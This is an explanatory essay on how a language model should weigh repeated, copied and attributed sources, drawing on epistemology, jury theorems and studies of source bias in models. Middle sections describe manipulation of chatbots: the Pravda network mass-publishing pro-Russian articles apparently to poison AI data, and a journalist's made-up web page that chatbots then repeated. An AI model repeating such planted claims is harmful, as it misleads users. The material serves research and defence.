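$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The first fraction measures how strongly X's belief alone supports the claim, and the second measures how much Y's belief adds. If Y follows X blindly, the numerator and denominator of the second fraction are both 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by adopting only 40% of X's opinions, if that rate is the same for true and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

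A source that follows another can be reliable and unpredictable yet add no evidence about whether a claim is true. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who rolls a die during a logic exam. He copies his able neighbour Beth unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite of her answer. Chad is right more often than not, and nobody can be sure in advance what he will write. But anyone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

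On Goldman's account, Y's agreement with X counts if Y had some chance of noticing an error that X missed. Y might have seen the event separately, run a different experiment, or looked for flaws in X's reasons before agreeing. Barnett's exam can be used to quantify the effect of checking someone else's reasons. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her but finds and corrects half of her mistakes. They then agree on a correct answer 10 times in 12 and on a wrong one once in 12, so when they agree, they are right 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. Beth alone is right 83% of the time, and two students who agree after working separately would be right 96% of the time.

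A novice often can't tell which of these situations holds. Goldman concludes that when experts divide fairly evenly, a novice shouldn't automatically believe the larger side, because the smaller one may contain more reliable or more independent people. He would not expect a novice who knew how creationists and evolutionary scientists form their views to side with creationists just because there were more of them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people should assume independence until they have evidence against it, which would make counting supporters a reasonable default. That default may suit a panel of scientists who have reasons to criticise each other, but it suits web pages badly. Copying a page is very easy, and the calculation above showed that even a small suspicion of copying removes most of the evidential weight of a crowd's agreement.

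David Coady thinks Goldman's principle is false. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and gives a qualified defence of the practice. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of a weather forecaster whose predictions sensible local people repeat without checking. These people may know nothing about meteorology, but they can still be good judges of meteorologists because they have seen which forecasts came true. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise, and it makes their deference evidence that the forecaster is worth listening to. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, finds the argument persuasive and describes how it applies to climate science. On this argument, even if most climate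 scientists relied on a few colleagues for the claim that humans are warming the planet, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to rely on.

The bridge example shows how much such followers can add. Suppose half of all posters are careful and right 80% of the time, and half are careless and right 40% of the time, so that a random poster is right 60% of the time, as before. A reader can't tell the two kinds apart, but a local historian can do so imperfectly. She never checks a date, but she reposts 90% of what careful posters write and 30% of what careless ones write. Her repost of the 1934 claim raises the probability that its author is careful from 50% to 75%, apart from anything the date itself reveals. The author is then 70% likely to be right, so the post's ratio rises from 1.5 to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A repost from a second historian who judges authors equally well, and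 independently of the first, would raise it to about 3.2.

So Coady is right that people who check nothing can add weight to a claim. But his followers don't refute Goldman's equation, because they don't satisfy its condition. True posts come more often from careful authors, so the historian is more likely to repost a true date than a false one (70% against 45%), which makes her a discriminating reflector. However many people like her repost the claim, they can at most establish that its author is careful. A careful author's post has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is still lower than the registry's 9.

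Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether the follower's agreement was foreseeable. If we don't yet know what Chad thinks of Beth, we learn that he judged her reliable when he copies her exam answer. If we already know that he trusts her, the copying adds nothing, and his trust would count just as much if he missed the exam. For a search assistant, a link from a careful encyclopedia to a local history site is evidence that the site is reliable. Once the assistant has taken that into account, it should not raise its confidence again each time the encyclopedia repeats one of the site's dates.

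The historians also have to choose separately. If the second one reposts because the first did, her repost provides little evidence about the author. Economists call this an information cascade. Early choices sway later people so strongly that they disregard what they know themselves, so agreement among many people may depend on the first two or three choices. Coady uses this work to explain the part of Goldman's principle he thinks is true. Share counts and follower counts make cascades more likely because people can see how many others have shared a post before deciding whether to share it.

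### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who in 1785 worked out how often a majority vote gets the right answer to a question with two options. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Three voters produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

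Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time with eleven voters and about 98% with 101. The effect reverses when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, as can happen when they share a misconception. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority vote is right about 35% of the time with three voters and about 25% with eleven.

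These are averages over every way the vote might go. A model reading posts can see the actual vote, and the strength of that evidence depends on the margin. A six-to-five split has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as one post alone, because five posts on each side cancel out. Eleven posts to none would have a ratio of 86 if the posts were really independent. A headline such as "most websites say 1934" doesn't give the margin, so a reader can't tell how strong the evidence is.

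The weak point is independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* is in tension with the other premise, competence. People become competent by reading good sources and talking to informed people, and if they all read the same sources, they will make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the famous conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because it rests on unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) had already proved a version of the theorem from more defensible premises, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups.

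A crowd whose members all use the same method can be no more accurate than that method. In an extreme example from Barnett, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people tell it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. When Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, the two answers are equally probable, because any one of the millions would have given the same answer as the rest. This is true even if they never copied each other or met. Similarly, a thousand visitors who read the date off one plaque are only as reliable as the plaque.

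Dependence between sources can also make their agreement stronger evidence. If two sources have complementary strengths and so rarely err on the same question, their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two independent sources with the same accuracy. In Barnett's limiting case, two sources are each right five times in six and never wrong together, so whenever they agree, they are right. A registry compiled from paperwork and a memoir by someone who crossed the bridge on its first day come closer to this than two registries do. A model checking a claim therefore has reason to look for a different kind of source rather than another of the same kind.

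### Links as votes and readers as correctors

The best case for popularity treats it as a jury. When the owner of one website links to another, the link resembles a vote for the page it points to, and PageRank gives more weight to votes from pages that have many links themselves. Masterton, Olsson and Angere (2016), in *Linking as voting*, set out to prove that this could track something besides popularity. They give every page an importance between 0 and 1. In their basic model, the probability that any other page links to page i depends only on its importance, I, through some function F. If page i receives N links out of a possible n − 1, then as the web grows

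$$\frac{N_i}{n-1} \to F(I_i)$$

Link counts end up ranking pages correctly as long as site owners are at least slightly better than chance at picking good pages. This follows from the law of large numbers, which also makes the share of heads settle at 50% in a long run of coin tosses. The paper also shows that PageRank becomes proportional to link counts in this model, and proves a similar result for a web where the owners of important pages choose their links better than others do.

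The theorem has the same condition as the jury theorem, so site owners must link independently of each other. Masterton and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use in practice. A rival model, by the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, leaves out judgement. A new page links to an existing one with a probability equal to that page's share of all existing links. Pages that already have links attract more, and a page can become famous through early luck. This rule produces a web much like the real one, in which a few pages have enormous numbers of links and most have hardly any. In such a web, a new link to a page is evidence of how many links the page already had, not of its quality.

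Both processes probably operate at once, and what matters for a model is how much the link count still reflects people's judgement. Age distorts the count. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2015), in *Ranking nodes in growing networks*, found that realistic effects of time make PageRank miss the most valuable items in a growing network under a broad range of conditions, and their results on real data broadly agreed. Links are also a poor measure of whether, say, a date is correct. "Importance" in the linking model covers any quality that makes a page worth linking to, and people link to pages because they are funny, useful or outrageous. Dong and colleagues found almost no relationship between PageRank and factual accuracy, which is what one would expect if most people link to pages for reasons other than accuracy.

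A second argument for popularity is that widely read pages get corrected. Suppose a page has a 40% chance of giving the wrong year, and each reader has a 2% chance of noticing the error and fixing it. After 100 readers, the chance that an error has survived is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that the page is right has risen from 60% to about 95%. Popularity makes the claim more likely to be true here through correction rather than votes. This works only if some readers know the answer and can change the page, and few people would change it for the worse. An open encyclopedia may meet those conditions for a well-known bridge, but a travel site with no means of correction doesn't become more accurate by having millions of readers.

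Nobody edits rumours centrally, but in his book, Coady argues that they usually become more credible as they spread, because people tend to pass on what they find plausible and drop what they don't. Alexandra objects that what a group finds plausible depends on what it already believes. Medieval Europeans who hated Jews found it plausible that Jews murdered Christian children, and the spread of that story was no evidence for it. Yet Alexandra grants that research has found workplace rumours to be mostly accurate, and to become more accurate as they circulate. Colleagues have a stake in getting the facts right, some know part of the truth, and everyone soon learns whose stories to discount. Little of this holds among strangers on social media, where someone can share a false claim about a bridge without consequence.

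### Why repetition convinces people

People tend to find a claim more believable when it is repeated, even if the repetition carries no information. In 1977, the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the new ones did not. This was the first demonstration of the illusory truth effect.

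Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the correct answer. One statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People who could correctly name the kilt when asked still found the statement more believable the second time. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Schuster and colleagues point to a 1992 experiment by Ian Begg and colleagues in which the effect of repetition overrode the credibility of the source.

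Familiarity is evidence that a claim is true if people hear true claims repeated more often than false ones. In a village where a true claim is three times as likely as a false one to be repeated, hearing a claim a second time has a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone who has forgotten who said it can reasonably rely on the feeling of having heard it before. That feeling can mislead when an experimenter, an advertiser or a government decides what gets repeated. If they repeat true and false claims equally often, the ratio falls to 1, and if they repeat false claims more often, it falls below 1, but the claims feel just as familiar.

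Being swayed by repetition is harder to excuse in language models than in people. Hasher's students saw the statements weeks apart and might not have remembered where they had seen them. In the experiment by Schuster's team, printing one account's table twice was enough to overturn the models' preference for a government source, even though the prompt contained both copies and the account's name. The models therefore had the information needed to work out that the second copy had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

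### Manufactured repetition

How much this matters depends on how often someone repeats a claim on purpose. Search engines have long faced this problem. People learned early on to raise a page's position in Google's results with coordinated links, called a Google bomb, and *Security Techniques for Prevention of Rank Manipulation in Social Tagging Services*, from 2014, notes that a malicious program can deliberately raise a page's rank. Language models are a new target for such efforts, because a page that no person visits can still reach people through a model's answer.

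The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Russian websites unrelated to the Soviet newspaper. The sites publish in dozens of languages and mostly reproduce material from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people read the sites, the group suspected that the articles were meant for the software that collects text for AI models.

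In an audit from March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, questioned ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no useful answer in 18%. Some answers linked directly to the network's articles. An audit from the previous year had found a similar rate, about 32%, for false stories from a different set of Russian-linked sites, which posed as American local newspapers. Such sites could mislead any model that favors sources with newspaper-like names, as the models tested by Schuster's team did.

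Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues challenged this conclusion later in 2025, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put their own questions to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to the network's sites, and most of those flagged the material as unverified or disputed. The chatbots tended to refer to these sites when a question closely matched a story that respectable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a data void, meaning a lack of good pages on a topic, rather than successful manipulation of the models.

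The 33% and 5% figures differ partly because the questions differed. NewsGuard chose claims that it knew the network had pushed, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Its 33% figure measures how models behave under pressure and is weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into the network. The 5% figure comes from only four chatbots and a short list of questions, so it isn't a rate for ordinary use either.

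The two explanations also overlap, because a poor page can prevail in a void and a network that publishes millions of articles will have something in most voids. In Bayesian terms, a report with a likelihood ratio barely above 1 decides the matter if no other report exists. The explanations differ on whether the number of copies matters. If voids fully explain the problem, one article would have had the same effect as fifty, and publishing a good page would fix it. If the copies themselves sway the model, it will go wrong even when a good page is available. The experiment by Schuster's team showed that copies can have this effect when an experimenter supplies the documents. Neither audit held the good pages fixed while varying the number of copies, so the audits don't show how often this happens on the web.

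When no other source covers a subject, a single web page can be enough to make language models repeat a false claim, as a test from February 2026 shows. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He made up everything in it, including the championship it cited, and ranked himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking to people who asked, though they sometimes added that it might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Nobody else had written on the subject, so the models had no other source to compare the page with, but a careful reader would still have noticed that all the evidence for Germain's skill came from his own article.

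AI-written text creates repetition without anyone intending to deceive. In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to just over a dozen questions. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. ChatGPT cited it on more obscure subjects, such as the finances of Iranian institutions, but not on several well-known subjects where Grokipedia had drawn criticism for falsehoods. This pattern fits the data-void explanation.

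It is hard to tell how many independent sources are behind AI-written text. Two AI-written pages may give the same date because the models that wrote them learned it from the same forum post. Like Barnett's chicken-sexers, neither copied the other, but together they should count as one opinion. Many Grokipedia entries are also adapted from Wikipedia, whose editors may have taken the date from a newspaper that took it from the town's website. An assistant that finds 1934 in all four places can show the user four links, even though perhaps only one person ever looked up the date.

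## Should a model ignore who is speaking and judge the claim alone?

A developer who worries that a model defers too readily to official or famous names could hide who wrote each document, so that the model judges only the text. Under this policy of source-blindness, a registry's label would not affect the model's judgment, and neither would swapping the bylines on news articles, as Khan's team did.

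The case for ignoring who is speaking has two premises. An argument's validity, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, does not depend on who makes it. And a judge who pays attention to authors lets in prejudice against some of them. A fair model should therefore ignore authors. Models sometimes produce this reasoning. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning and evidence "rather than who is making it".

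### A proof, a survey and a witness

A reader can check every step of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the proof is equally valid whether a professor or a crank presents it. It starts by assuming that someone has a complete, finite list of the primes. Multiplying them all together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. That number must therefore have a prime factor missing from the list, so the list was incomplete.

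Someone with a day to spend on a 200-page proof has to judge it without reading most of the steps, and the author's record is evidence about those steps. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) similarly argues that an essay's publication in a demanding journal is imperfect evidence that its reasoning is good. Until readers have checked an argument themselves, they can reasonably let who wrote it affect their confidence that it is valid, even though its validity doesn't depend on the author.

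Suppose a leaflet states that 62% of a town's residents want cars off the bridge, that the council should do what most residents want, and that the council should therefore ban cars. The argument is valid, but the model can't see the survey behind the 62%. If it ignores the source, it can only judge whether the figure sounds plausible. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that sounding plausible is not enough reason to believe a claim, especially one that is only a guess. He allows that a plausible claim may be worth believing if someone sincerely asserts it and little is at stake. But sincerity is a fact about the speaker, and the model can't judge it from the claim alone, because a statistics office and a campaigner who invented the number could write the same sentence.

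An eyewitness report gives the model even less to inspect. "The barrier was up when the lorry crossed" contains no reasoning or data to check. Its value as evidence depends on where the witness stood, how well she could see and whether she is related to the driver. Without those facts, the model can't tell whether the speaker was even there.

So the premise about validity is true, but it applies only to the step from premises to conclusion. A proof consists entirely of such steps, but they are only a small part of the leaflet's argument, and the witness's report contains none.

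Good evidence supports the premise about prejudice. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 topics. The models gave policy statements lower agreement scores when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". In one case, which Loi discusses, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero, and the model's output gave the reason that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. Germani and Spitale call the pattern anti-Chinese bias, while Loi suspects a narrower penalty for opinions that don't fit the speaker. On either reading, the models scored the same text differently because of the speaker's stated nationality.

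Hiding the author is a good remedy for this when the model is judging a proof. For the survey, a developer could hide the pollster's nationality but keep the sample size and the question's wording. The witness is the hardest case, because describing who she is and how she came to be at the barrier may also reveal the traits that attract prejudice.

Hiding every name also keeps a model from telling whether a claim comes from many sources or from one source repeating it. Repetition swayed the models in Schuster's tests most when neither side had a source. A model that couldn't see sources would not be swayed by prestige, but it would be easier to mislead by copying the same claim many times.

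### One argument under two letterheads

Loi, of the University of Milan, began with 26 exploratory tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o in the winter of 2025–26. An auditing program showed the model a short policy argument, asked it to rate the argument's strength from 0 to 1, and then usually presented the same text under six different names. One text defended Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. Sonnet 4 rated it 0.65 without a name and 0.60 under Saskia Esken, a leader of the centre-left SPD. It commented that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance on spending. But its rating of a text in favour of reforming the debt brake rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under Christian Lindner, a fiscally conservative former finance minister. Its explanation was that the economic case must be strong to have overcome his ideology. The model gave no rule for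 when an unexpected speaker should lower a rating and when one should raise it.

These tests are weak evidence of cause, because nearly all the ratings came from successive turns of one conversation, where earlier answers could influence later ones. Loi has withdrawn several claims he based on them in an earlier version of the paper, including a three-to-one asymmetry. He has also dropped his explanation that models gave identical ratings in some conversations because they had noticed the test.

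He then ran a larger study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, and publicly registered its design in advance. It used three pairs of opposing texts, on American AI policy, the German debt brake and Swiss nuclear energy. Each text appeared under paired names with its wording unchanged, and the model gave each rating in a separate request. The study collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and an automated evaluator called Jev. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two texts under the names of CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and College Republicans, a conservative student organisation.

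| Text | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The effect of the name on Sol's scores depended on the argument it was attached to. The gap between the two names was 0.28 on one text and 0.02 in the opposite direction on the other. A fixed bonus for College Republicans would have raised both texts' scores equally, and a weaker security text would have scored low under both names, so even together these explanations can't account for the gaps. Sol and the two newer Claude models also showed effects of this kind on at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while GPT-4o and Jev stayed below Loi's threshold of 0.05 on every pair he tested.

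The study had no condition without a name, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the students' name raised it. It also doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. Sol's written assessment questioned whether an anti-war group would have made the security argument, but the two groups may also differ in familiarity, expertise and credibility. A model's explanation also need not match the computation behind its score, and Loi read the explanations for only five pairs, which he chose after collecting the data. The results don't establish a bias for or against a political side, because Sonnet 4.5 treated the far-right AfD and the Young Liberals differently even though both were on the same side of the debt-brake debate. A small effect in GPT-4o doesn't prove that it ignores sources.

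The study does support a complaint about confusing two questions, how strong an argument is and whether its byline is accurate. Sol had to rate the strength of an argument whose wording stayed the same. Doubt about whether CODEPINK wrote it is a reason to distrust the byline, and Loi objects when that doubt affects the argument's score without any stated connection to its merits.

### When a surprising speaker deserves credit

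Loi distinguishes verification, in which a judge can inspect everything that matters, from testimony, in which the judge can't. He thinks ignoring the source is correct for proofs and logical derivations. But most of what models read is testimony, and he does not recommend source-blindness as the cure there. He says it would mean ignoring relevant information.

His main example is testimony against interest, such as a tobacco executive who admits that smoking is harmful. Likelihood ratios show why it can deserve extra weight. Suppose a green group would endorse a carbon tax with probability 0.95 if the tax would work and 0.85 if it wouldn't. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is very weak evidence. A conservative institute whose donors dislike taxes would endorse the same tax with probability 0.2 if it would work and 0.04 if it wouldn't. Its endorsement has a ratio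 of 5, even if the two groups publish identical arguments.

A statement against the speaker's own interests deserves extra credit only if the speaker really made it, the harm to those interests is real and bears on reliability, and the judge knows enough about the setting to assess that harm. Loi notes that a well-known manual of persuasion advises people to admit a weakness first, because audiences take the admission for honesty. A concession that seems to harm the speaker's interests can therefore serve them.

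A surprising endorsement is also more likely to be a fake. Suppose that whenever the institute has not endorsed the tax, there is a 10% chance that someone circulates a forged endorsement. The ratio falls from 5 to

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1}{0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.28}{0.136} \approx 2.1$$

More forgery would push the ratio closer to 1, where the endorsement provides no evidence, but not below 1 unless forgers favoured false claims. So a suspicious byline is a reason to treat a text as anonymous, but hardly ever as worse than anonymous. Yet Sonnet 4 scored the debt-brake argument lower under Esken's name than under no name.

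### Loi's proposed constitution

Loi argues that developers should write down the norms by which a model forms and expresses beliefs, much as Anthropic wrote down ethical principles for its models. He describes two kinds of "epistemic constitution" that could do this. A "Platonic" constitution specifies correct reasoning in advance, from a supposedly privileged standpoint, and has the model ignore who is speaking by default. A "Liberal" constitution, which claims no such standpoint, sets procedures that protect shared inquiry and lets a model consider sources if it can explain why. Loi draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's view that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and evaluating their arguments.

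Loi gives two arguments for the Liberal version. The first is that the speaker's identity is sometimes evidence about whether a claim is true, so a rule that ignores it discards evidence. A careful Platonist could accept this and add rules about sources, such as giving extra weight to testimony against the speaker's own interest. Loi's second, deeper argument is that nobody can write those rules in advance, because the penalty for disagreeing with one's own group varies by group and setting. A uniform weight would ignore these differences, and no list of exceptions could cover them all.

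The easier argument is enough to refute the view that a model should always ignore who is speaking, but the deeper one proves less than Loi wants. Bayes' rule is itself a general rule fixed in advance, and it accounts for different costs through different probabilities, though nobody can list those probabilities beforehand. A Platonist who prescribes Bayes' rule and a Liberal who asks the model to reason about each speaker could end up with much the same model.

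Loi adapts an idea from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon to test proposed norms. A norm fails if anyone who wants inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it, given their complaints against it. A whistleblower, for example, could reject a norm of ignoring what people stand to lose by speaking. Loi derives eight principles from this test.

| Principle | What it asks of a model |
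|---|---|
| Transparency | Give its reasons and its judgements about sources, without presenting them as a verified record of its own computation |
| Costly signal crediting | Give more weight to testimony when the speaker bore a real cost that bears on reliability |
| Challenge-responsiveness | Answer objections with reasons, rather than dropping the claim or repeating it |
| Revisability | Change its policies for good reasons, but not under social pressure alone |
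| Calibration | Avoid both overconfidence and excessive hedging |
| Provenance | Show whether a claim comes from training, inference, the conversation or retrieval |
| Representation fairness | Describe disputed positions without distorting or omitting them |
| Gaming resistance | Keep its judgements stable when only the framing changes |

Four "orientations" describe how a model should apply the principle about what speakers stand to lose. It should work out what position a speaker would normally take, using documented commitments rather than stereotypes, and then what the speaker would lose by departing from it. It should assess separately the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source and the likelihood that the source really said it. It should also consider what the speaker is in a position to know, since an oncologist and a nutritionist have different access to the facts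 about chemotherapy. In mixed cases, Loi would have the model divide the task. With the leaflet about the bridge, it would check the logic without considering the author, look into who produced the 62% figure, and tell the user how it had treated each part.

Some of the principles are in tension. Gaming resistance requires the same judgement across equivalent framings, while costly signal crediting requires a different judgement when the speaker changes. A model can satisfy both only if it distinguishes new bylines that change the evidence from those that don't. Keeping Loi's three questions separate helps, because the model can keep its rating of the argument fixed while changing the probability it assigns to the conclusion.

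Loi also accepts that two systems could follow the same norms and reach different conclusions. That makes compliance hard to audit, since a biased model's ratings could be defended as a reasonable view of what somebody stands to lose, and he leaves auditable standards for future work. He admits other limits. His norms cover a model's own reasoning but not the experiments and debates that correct human reasoning from outside. He doesn't say how to build the norms into a model, or whether current models could follow them. His evidence comes from a few policy topics and recognisable political groups.

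### Why hearers depend on speakers

None of the main philosophical theories of testimony recommends ignoring who is speaking. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from how much people believe without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. He describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, so nobody, including any of the 99 authors, could check the result alone.

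Hardwig claims that a layperson's trust in an expert isn't evidence for what the expert believes. He means that the case for a claim doesn't get stronger when a layperson hears of the expert's evidence. Goldman's blind followers add no evidence for the same reason. This is compatible with giving the expert's word a likelihood ratio, because it can raise the layperson's own confidence without adding to the total evidence for the claim.

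He also asks when a layperson may reject an expert because of facts about the expert, such as having a stake in the answer or covering for colleagues. He suggests that such objections carry more weight from a layperson than from a fellow expert, who can test the argument and so has less need to consider the expert's motives. This makes Loi's distinction a matter of degree, because facts about the speaker matter more when the hearer can check less of the argument.

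The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces an older dispute, over when a hearer may believe a speaker, to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Reductionists, following Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists, following Reid, hold that hearers may believe what they are told unless they have a reason for doubt. Reductionists object that this would allow people to believe any anonymous blogger. Anti-reductionists reply that small children learn from their parents without any track record to go on, and that checking one person's word usually means relying on someone else's.

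A language model resembles the child because almost everything it has learned came from text that people wrote, so most of its reasons for trusting one source depend on other sources. Under strict reductionism, it could believe very little beyond what it can calculate or test. Anti-reductionism lets it believe more, and looks closer to ignoring who is speaking because it makes trust the default for everyone. But that default can't resolve a conflict between documents. If a registry gives 1931 and a post gives 1934, each is a reason to doubt the other, and the model needs to know something about the two sources to decide between them.

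### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski's preemption thesis, which she argues for in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, holds that once a hearer has found an authority, the authority's belief replaces the hearer's other reasons rather than adding to them. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a companion condition, content-independence, which says that the hearer would have had reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it. This is the reverse of ignoring who is speaking, since the hearer attends to the speaker and sets the content aside.

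Her critics hold that people should treat an authority's word as a very strong reason and weigh it alongside their other reasons. Jennifer Lackey objects that if it replaced those reasons, people could be justified in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who tells them that women are inherently inferior to men.

The two views can lead to the same answer with different confidence. Suppose an authority is right 90% of the time about yes-or-no questions and a hearer is right 70% of the time, independently. A hearer who overrules the authority whenever they disagree will be right only 70% of the time, so deferring is better. This is the track-record argument for preemption. Adding up the reasons also favors the authority's answer, because the authority's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the hearer's are about 2.3 to 1. However, the authority is right 95% of the time when the two agree and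 79% of the time when they disagree. A hearer who discarded their own reasons would be 90% confident in both cases.

The hearer loses no evidence through preemption if the authority has already taken the hearer's reasons into account. For example, a patient shouldn't count again a symptom that the doctor has already recorded, but should count one they forgot to mention.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to people who consult AI systems that outperform human experts. He argues that AI makes preemption riskier. A strong track record can lead users to assume that a system has considered everything they know. Systems that shape what people read can entrench mistakes unnoticed. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left with no understanding of the case. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the system's output joins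 the user's own reasons. In his detailed version, users defer by default but withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- the question falls outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable
- the system shows bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Outside those situations the user simply defers, so the rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests.

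Lange writes about people deferring to an AI. If we replace the user with a model and the AI with a registry, the conditions about domain and errors carry over easily, but the condition about disagreement has to change. No single post is comparable to the registry, so under that condition the model would keep deferring to the registry, even though six independent posts can together outweigh it. The model should instead compare the combined weight of the sources on each side.

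The condition about fresh reasons is harder for a model to apply than for a person. Models usually recall claims without their sources, so a model that remembers 1931 may have learned it from the same registry it is now reading. In that case, treating the memory as a fresh reason would count the registry twice, which is the mistake that preemption prevents.

Lange's worries also apply differently to models. He fears that experts who defer will lose their skills, but a model doesn't get worse at checking dates because it relied on a registry in one conversation, although training that rewarded deference might have that effect. Opacity is often less of a problem, because many documents give their reasons and the model can read them. Scale is a bigger problem for a model than for a person, because a popular model that relies on a bad registry may give the same wrong year to everyone who asks.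 Overall, weighing a source as one reason among others carries over to models better than preemption does, because a model often has several documents that the source did not draw on.

### When a model can check for itself

The better the check on a claim, the less it matters who made it. Suppose one source is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and a claim from each passes a check that works equally well on both.

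| Check | Weaker source | Stronger source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% |
| Weak: passes 90% of true claims and 45% of false ones | 75% | 97% |
| Strong: passes all true claims and 1% of false ones | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The gap between the sources is 35 percentage points with no check and less than one point after the strong check. A model should therefore ignore who is speaking when it can fully verify the claim, and rely more on the source the less it can verify.

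Computer-checked mathematics is very close to that limit. Every step of a proof is written in a formal language, and a program confirms that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If a model runs the program, it makes no difference whether the proof came from a Fields medallist, an amateur or another model. This also removes the difficulty with the 200-page proof, since the program checks all of it. The model may still have to rely on testimony, however. The formal statement may differ from the theorem in the headline, so someone has to compare the two, and a message announcing that a proof has passed is only a report until the model runs the checker itself.

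A model can check part of the survey without trusting the pollster. If the pollster publishes the individual answers, the model can recompute the 62% in seconds and test whether it holds under a different weighting, but it can't confirm that interviewers spoke to the people in the file. Almost none of the witness's report can be checked this way, because nobody can go back and watch the lorry cross. A log from the barrier's motor might settle the question, but the model would then be trusting whoever kept the log.

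A search assistant often "checks" a claim by looking for other pages, which has the same limit. Hardwig says that a layperson who consults one expert about another has only "extended and refined" his reliance on experts. Similarly, a model that finds the registry's date on two more websites has more testimony, but it still has to check where those sites got the date.

With better tools, a model can also use what it knows about sources to decide what to check. Hardwig observes that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems fishy. A model with limited time could likewise recompute the leaflet's figure before the statistics office's. But it would have to do the check, and Pradhan and Goley's models rarely noticed impossible statistics while combining sources.

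## What makes a source credible, and can a model tell?

When a model can't check a claim itself, it has to judge the source, often in a field it knows poorly. Laypeople face the same problem when two experts contradict each other, and philosophers have worked out tests for deciding which one to trust. Encyclopedia editors, doctors and rating companies have written rankings of sources for everyday use.

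### Tests for someone who isn't an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, signs of interest or bias, and each expert's track record. Agreement helps only if the people who agree are at least partly independent, as his example of the guru showed.

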